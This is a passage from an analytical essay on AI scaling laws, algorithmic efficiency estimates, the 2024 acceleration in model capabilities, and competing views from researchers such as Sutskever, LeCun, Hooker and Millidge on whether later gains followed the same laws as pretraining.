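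Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The first two LLaMA generations gave yearly factors of 5 and 4, while the third gave 20. After including statistical uncertainty, Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The next table combines these values with an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year.

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years |
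|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 4.1 times | 69 times |
| 6 | 25 times | 15,000 times |
| 50 | 205 times | 8.6 million times |

A forecast that uses only the middle row looks far more certain than the evidence allows.

### Gains that depend on scale

The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as $aC^{-p}$ with the old method and $bC^{-q}$ with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives the number of times more compute the old method needs:

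$$A(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/p} C^{\,q/p - 1}.$$

If the exponents are the same, *A* is constant, but if *q* is 20% larger than *p*, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies *A* by about 1.6. An observer would see algorithmic efficiency improve every year, even though researchers had made only one discovery and companies had since only bought more processors.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that support this objection. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs, the older design, to reach one loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Later changes, such as new activation functions, reduced compute by small amounts that hardly depended on scale. Extrapolating these results, the study estimates that all the improvements it considered together reduced the compute needed about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold at the training compute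 typical of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger reduction came from two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and Chinchilla's better split between model size and data.

The choice of baseline then determines the apparent rate of progress. For mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more and more compute, the calculated efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

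The experiments used Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation, and better tuning might make LSTMs look more efficient. Historical data also seemed to contradict the experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and its fits suggested that changes in the exponents contributed very little. But compute and methods improved together over those years, so even small controlled experiments are better suited to separating their effects than historical data.

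*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates what is at stake with a deliberately extreme model. In place of capability = *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute, it considers

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

Here a better algorithm brings no benefit once *A* exceeds *T*, so even a sudden research advance has no further effect until compute increases. The paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods, and progress would slow by less than the past relationship suggests.

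### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues also tested whether capabilities had begun to rise faster. The best-fitting break in the trend came in April 2024, when the rate rose 95%, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up by about 90%. The doubling time of METR's time horizons similarly fell in 2024, from about seven months to four.

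Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but OpenAI didn't preview o1 until September, and the capability estimates for individual models show progress both before and after that date.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | No | 1.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | No | 1.97 |
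| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2.65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.30 units ahead of Claude 3 Opus after about seven months. That was faster than the old trend, so reasoning models can't have caused the whole acceleration, though part of the gain may have made up for the slow year before. Two months later, o1 added another 0.31 units, which would have taken almost eleven months at the old rate. It stayed ahead of GPT-4.5, the much larger conventional model that OpenAI released afterwards.

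The date of the break is uncertain. On artificial data with no acceleration, Ho and colleagues' method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The increase in the real data fell just short of the doubling they required. Their benchmarks also contain many mathematics and reasoning tasks, on which reasoning models gain the most, so the acceleration may be smaller for other kinds of work.

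*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites another estimate, that changing from conventional to reasoning models is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. With Ho and colleagues' average *k*, that equals 0.39 capability units. From April 2024 to the release of GPT-5, the faster trend added about 0.45 units more than the old one would have. A single improvement could therefore account for most of the difference, even though a fitted line shows it as a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Forecasters need to distinguish a one-off gain from a lasting increase, because a one-off gain stops adding to the trend once every leading model has it.

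## Whether later gains followed the same law

A one-off gain and a lasting acceleration can look alike on a chart, so telling them apart requires some idea of what caused the gain. People often explain progress since 2022 by saying it followed "the scaling laws", a phrase they use for at least four different claims. Some of these claims fit the later gains much better than others.

### Four meanings of "the same law"

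Gains from instruction tuning, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning do not literally follow the same law, because the equations of 2020 and 2022 have no term for these methods. Even pretraining gains fit those equations with the same constants only as long as developers keep the same recipe.

A looser claim is that the mathematical form stays the same while the constants change. That claim holds well for pretraining. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a standard network with one that gains parameters during training. The growing network had a better exponent, so its lead should widen with scale. The researchers fitted a law to smaller runs, then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest fitted run. Its loss was on the predicted curve or slightly below it, and the lead widened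 as expected. Reinforcement learning fits the old form only near its ceiling, where the sigmoid approaches a power law plus a constant. Even there, the sigmoid describes the share of problems solved rather than the loss.

Others mean only that more compute brings a predictable gain. Repeated attempts at a problem meet this standard over the ranges researchers have tested, and so does reinforcement learning within a single run. Instruction tuning hardly meets it, because the kind of examples mattered more than their number. The best equation from that work describes how answers get worse when a developer optimises too hard against a reward model.

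The broadest meaning comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and self-play won in Go twenty years later, and statistical methods displaced hand-built ones in speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

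Reasoning models fit this lesson well because they learn through reinforcement learning and search by trying several lines of thought. InstructGPT fits less well because it depended on contractors who wrote and ranked answers by hand. But the lesson contains no equation or date, so it would have fitted reasoning models equally well if they had arrived in 2021 or 2035. It also doesn't commit anyone to language models. The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* names Sutton himself among the leaders of a group who think the scaling laws no longer hold.

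| Source of gains | Same constants | Same form | Predictable return on compute | Bitter lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Only with a fixed recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction tuning and human feedback | No | No | Little evidence | Partly |
| More reasoning at answer time | No | Roughly, for repeated attempts | Yes, over the ranges tested | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | No | Only near the ceiling | Yes, within a run | Yes |

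### The case for continuity

Someone can admit that the equations changed and still hold that the same process lies behind the progress. The argument has four premises:

1. Loss keeps falling as training compute grows.
2. Lower loss brings new abilities.
3. Later methods only elicit abilities that the base model already has.
4. Those methods also give predictable returns on compute.

If all four are true, pretraining still determines what AI can do, and post-training determines how much of it users see.

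The obvious objection to the claim about loss comes from OpenAI's own record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published in November. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a bend that a smooth law gives no reason to expect. At the later rate, three years of the earlier progress would take about five months.

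The scaling law relates loss to compute, not to time, so a pause in building larger models wouldn't contradict it. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the AI news site Transformer reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025. Continuing the pattern of earlier GPT releases would have meant a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which needed at least 200,000 processors and probably more. Josh You thought it would have been irresponsible to tie up about half the company's processors for three months, since OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. This explains why a company might have paused, but checking whether the law held during the pause would require knowing the compute used to reach each loss.

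Even if the loss keeps falling as predicted, the law for loss doesn't show how much ability a given reduction adds. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that when the text and the training objective stay fixed, each increase in raw compute adds so little ability that developers with small budgets will nearly catch up with the leaders. Pachocki, by contrast, expects that as the loss approaches its floor, smaller reductions will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

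That disagreement concerns the premise that lower loss brings new abilities. Pachocki supports the premise with examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and each later fall in loss brought another new ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and began to get groundbreaking results.

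Philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) object in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the prediction of unexpected abilities can't be tested, unlike the prediction that error falls as a power of compute. No result could contradict a prediction that doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. Pachocki's forecast has this weakness, since he expects transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Zvi separately points out that losses and mathematical ability improved over the same years as nearly everything else about the models, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other.

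Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, gives a reason to expect the link to weaken. A model learns the text it trains on, and most web text is not about the things developers want. A strong model can often predict a mathematics textbook more easily than a stranger's blog, because the textbook is formulaic while the blogger goes off on tangents and mentions friends by name. Once a model has learned the basics, getting better at predicting general web text may therefore improve its mathematics very little.

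Controlled experiments support a more modest version of the premise, that lower loss on suitable text tends to bring greater ability. Models trained on the same text did about equally well on many tasks when their losses were equal. In chess, ranking models by pretraining loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by strength after long reinforcement learning. A forecaster could make the stronger claim testable by listing, before the next model exists, tasks that no current model can do but that the next one should manage at a loss of 0.70.

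On elicitation, Pachocki writes that GPT-4 could already use chains of thought productively, and that this led OpenAI to develop the ability further and create reasoning models. But saying that a model "already has" an ability can mean very little, because a base model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability and so, in the strictest sense, already has every ability. If a solution would come up once in 400,000 attempts, most people would say that training which makes it routine has taught the model something.

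The uneven gains also look odd if post-training merely releases a general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt argues that models keep improving at programming and mathematics because a program can grade the answers, while their writing quality and simple logic stagnate or decline. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell training data, thinks most economically valuable skills barely appear in existing datasets.

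A defender of the premise can answer that uneven gains are to be expected because OpenAI chose which abilities to elicit. Hunt is only about 40% confident in his own view, and Ho has a commercial interest in his. Millidge told Patel that in practice reinforcement learning already carries over to tasks outside its training. The base model strongly affects what later training can reach, but no one has shown that later training only elicits abilities the base model already has.

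The best-known evidence for predictable returns is the chart of o1's results. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* quotes the caption's claim that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute. But OpenAI drew that chart when post-training still used little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that until about September 2024 most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. A company whose post-training compute is 1% of its pretraining compute can increase it tenfold and add only about 9% to its total, but a second tenfold increase would bring post-training level with pretraining. The published forecasts for reinforcement learning also extend only two or three times beyond the compute range used to fit them. Millidge notes that there is still no widely accepted public scaling law for reinforcement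 learning, though he thinks companies probably have their own.

The last two premises are also in tension. If later methods only bring out what is already in the base model, their gains must stop once they have brought it all out. The gains can continue only if the base model keeps improving or the methods also teach something new. A defender of continuity has to assume that the base model keeps improving, so the whole argument depends on pretraining.

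### The case for a break

From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly while the reported loss of their base models barely changed. This is the most direct evidence that something other than the old law contributed to the gains. A forecaster who knew those losses in advance would have predicted little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Zvi concludes that the loss misses at least half the picture. The doubts about OpenAI's tokenizer make it less certain that the loss stayed flat, but only a large error could hide a fall big enough to explain the gains.

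Reinforcement learning curves level off at ceilings that depend on the training recipe, so the amount of compute alone is not enough to predict the result.

The scaling laws also did not predict that reinforcement learning on checkable answers would work. Kaplan and colleagues' equations describe how a language model's loss falls as developers increase model size, data and compute, so they don't cover the effects of a new training method.

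Defenders of continuity reply that the new methods worked only once base models were good enough, and there is good evidence for this. In Google's experiments, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting each helped large models but made small ones worse. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, so a company that had tried DeepSeek's method on GPT-2 would probably have seen no progress.

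This shows that a good base model was necessary, but not that it was sufficient. OpenAI had GPT-4 by March 2023 and previewed o1 in September 2024, so the necessary base existed for at least eighteen months before the first product that used it this way. The scaling laws could help predict when base models would become capable of productive reasoning, but not how long researchers would take to exploit that capability. It is also unclear how to divide the credit, because if neither the base model nor the method of using it achieves much without the other, the gain can't be split into separate shares.

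### An old base with new training, and the reverse

Suppose one model has a base like GPT-3 and today's best post-training, while another has today's best base but no post-training, only a well-written prompt. If pretraining supplies the abilities and later methods only elicit them, the second model should be far ahead when given the right prompt. If later methods add abilities of their own, the first should do surprisingly well.

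Nobody has published exactly this experiment, but DeepSeek came close with distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. According to its longer account of R1, the company assembled about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. It then trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them by ordinary next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. The table compares some of the six models' single-attempt scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam with those of other models.

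| Model | Parameters | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 Base | 671 billion | None, only a prompt | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | Conventional, without long reasoning | 9.3% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | R1's solutions | 28.9% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | R1's solutions | 50.4% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | R1's solutions | 72.6% |
| Qwen | 32 billion | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
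| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | The full procedure | 79.8% |

The smallest distilled model did almost twice as well as a base model with more than 400 times its parameters. But parameter count alone is a poor guide here, because small models now train on far more text than large ones once did. The corrected Chinchilla equation gives a loss of about 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, like those of the Llama 3 family, and 2.01 for a model with GPT-3's size and amount of training text. The distilled Llama is therefore quite close in predicted loss to the imagined GPT-3 with modern post-training, and it solved half of the exam. In 2021, the best AI score on MATH, a generally easier test, was 6.9%.

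This result supports the view that later methods added something of their own, but post-training was not the only thing that changed. The equation assumes the same kind of text throughout, and Meta had years to find better text than OpenAI used in 2020. The smallest Qwen model also started from a base specialised in mathematics. Millidge thinks better text is a large part of why very small models now beat the largest ones of a few years ago. A model trained on ordinary web pages has to learn gossip and forum styles before it reaches advanced mathematics, while carefully chosen text lets a small model learn the mathematics. GPT-3 trained on its original text might never solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to begin.

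Other results in the table suggest that the strength of the base model matters. DeepSeek trained the small models on solutions that came from its training of a very large one. When it instead ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for more than 10,000 steps, the model reached only 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve small models, but that going beyond the current limits may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer at the frontier cannot rely on distillation in this way, because it has no stronger model to copy.

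Distillation also helped less on tasks that require factual knowledge. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the smallest distilled model scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%. An old base model given the new training would therefore probably do well in mathematics but badly on questions that depend on specialist facts.

The imagined new base model without post-training is harder to judge from one attempt per problem. With hundreds of attempts, DeepSeek-V3 Base would solve many more problems, and the work of Yue and colleagues suggests that it might even catch up with its reinforcement-trained version. In that sense the base model already had the abilities, but a user who can't recognise the correct answer among hundreds would gain little from them. No company has released such results for a base model of late 2026, which could perform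 much better when prompted than DeepSeek's did.

### What the main participants expect

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known case for a break in November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies loved scaling because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, while money spent on research might give nothing. But the data are finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concludes that the field is returning "to the age of research again, just with big computers".

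Sutskever's deeper reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are a more extreme version of the first. He suspects that companies make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models score so well but still make silly mistakes in ordinary work.

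Headlines made Sutskever's view sound more extreme than it was. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he soon clarified on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is therefore consistent with his view. OpenAI credits it to research as well as compute, which is roughly what he said progress would require.

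Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects to language models themselves. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks a system needs a model of how the world works, learned from sights, sounds and its own actions. His alternative, JEPA, predicts a compressed, abstract description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel, so it can ignore irrelevant details. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen. His company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this approach to planning in general.

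LeCun denies that predicting text well enough leads to human-level intelligence, so he could be right even if every scaling law for loss held perfectly. His position is harder to defend because text models have kept gaining abilities while the broader parts of his programme remain largely theoretical. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab and now runs Adaption Labs, told The Indian Express in 2026 that scaling laws were "broken" and that scaling up Transformers was finished. She expects no company to quadruple its model's size in a year, as was once routine. She thinks reinforcement learning and reasoning at answer time produce much larger gains for much less compute, which shifts the advantage from whoever owns the most processors to whoever has the best ideas.

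Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises Sara Hooker's essay *On the slow death of scaling*, which cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B does better than Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. These comparisons are good evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence against the scaling laws, which have included the amount of training data since 2020. Llama-3 8B was trained on an enormous amount. OpenAI's pretraining losses, published after Hooker's interview, show that pretraining was still improving, but not whether the models grew.

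Millidge accepts scaling but thinks people give the equations too much credit. He argues that strict laws exist only for the loss on a fixed kind of text, and that scaling in the style of Kaplan and Chinchilla played a relatively small part in recent progress. The industry kept using the word "scaling" as it moved from scaling parameters to scaling data, then reinforcement learning and inference. He also thinks scaling works only after researchers have solved problems with the objective, the data, the network, the optimiser and the hardware. He therefore reads the bitter lesson as a reason to work on whatever currently stops extra compute from helping.

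He says much of this is tacit knowledge from training models, and the published evidence only partly supports him. Among open base models, model size and the amount of training text explained most of the predictable variation in benchmark scores, but the largest recent gains came after pretraining.

Several people at the laboratories expect the present approach to go much further. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, insisted in 2025 that pretraining was not dead, according to Transformer. The Indian Express' interviewer said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had claimed that pretraining still brings gains and that reinforcement learning on a wider mix of tasks could improve general intelligence. Hooker disputed the first claim and agreed with the second.

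People who expect this need not believe that scaling up an unchanged recipe will be enough. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Zvi quotes, describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss are better at producing such ideas. Pachocki thinks this could lead to an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as his company's models suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 can't forecast these advances because they hold the recipe fixed, and in this loop the models would keep changing it.
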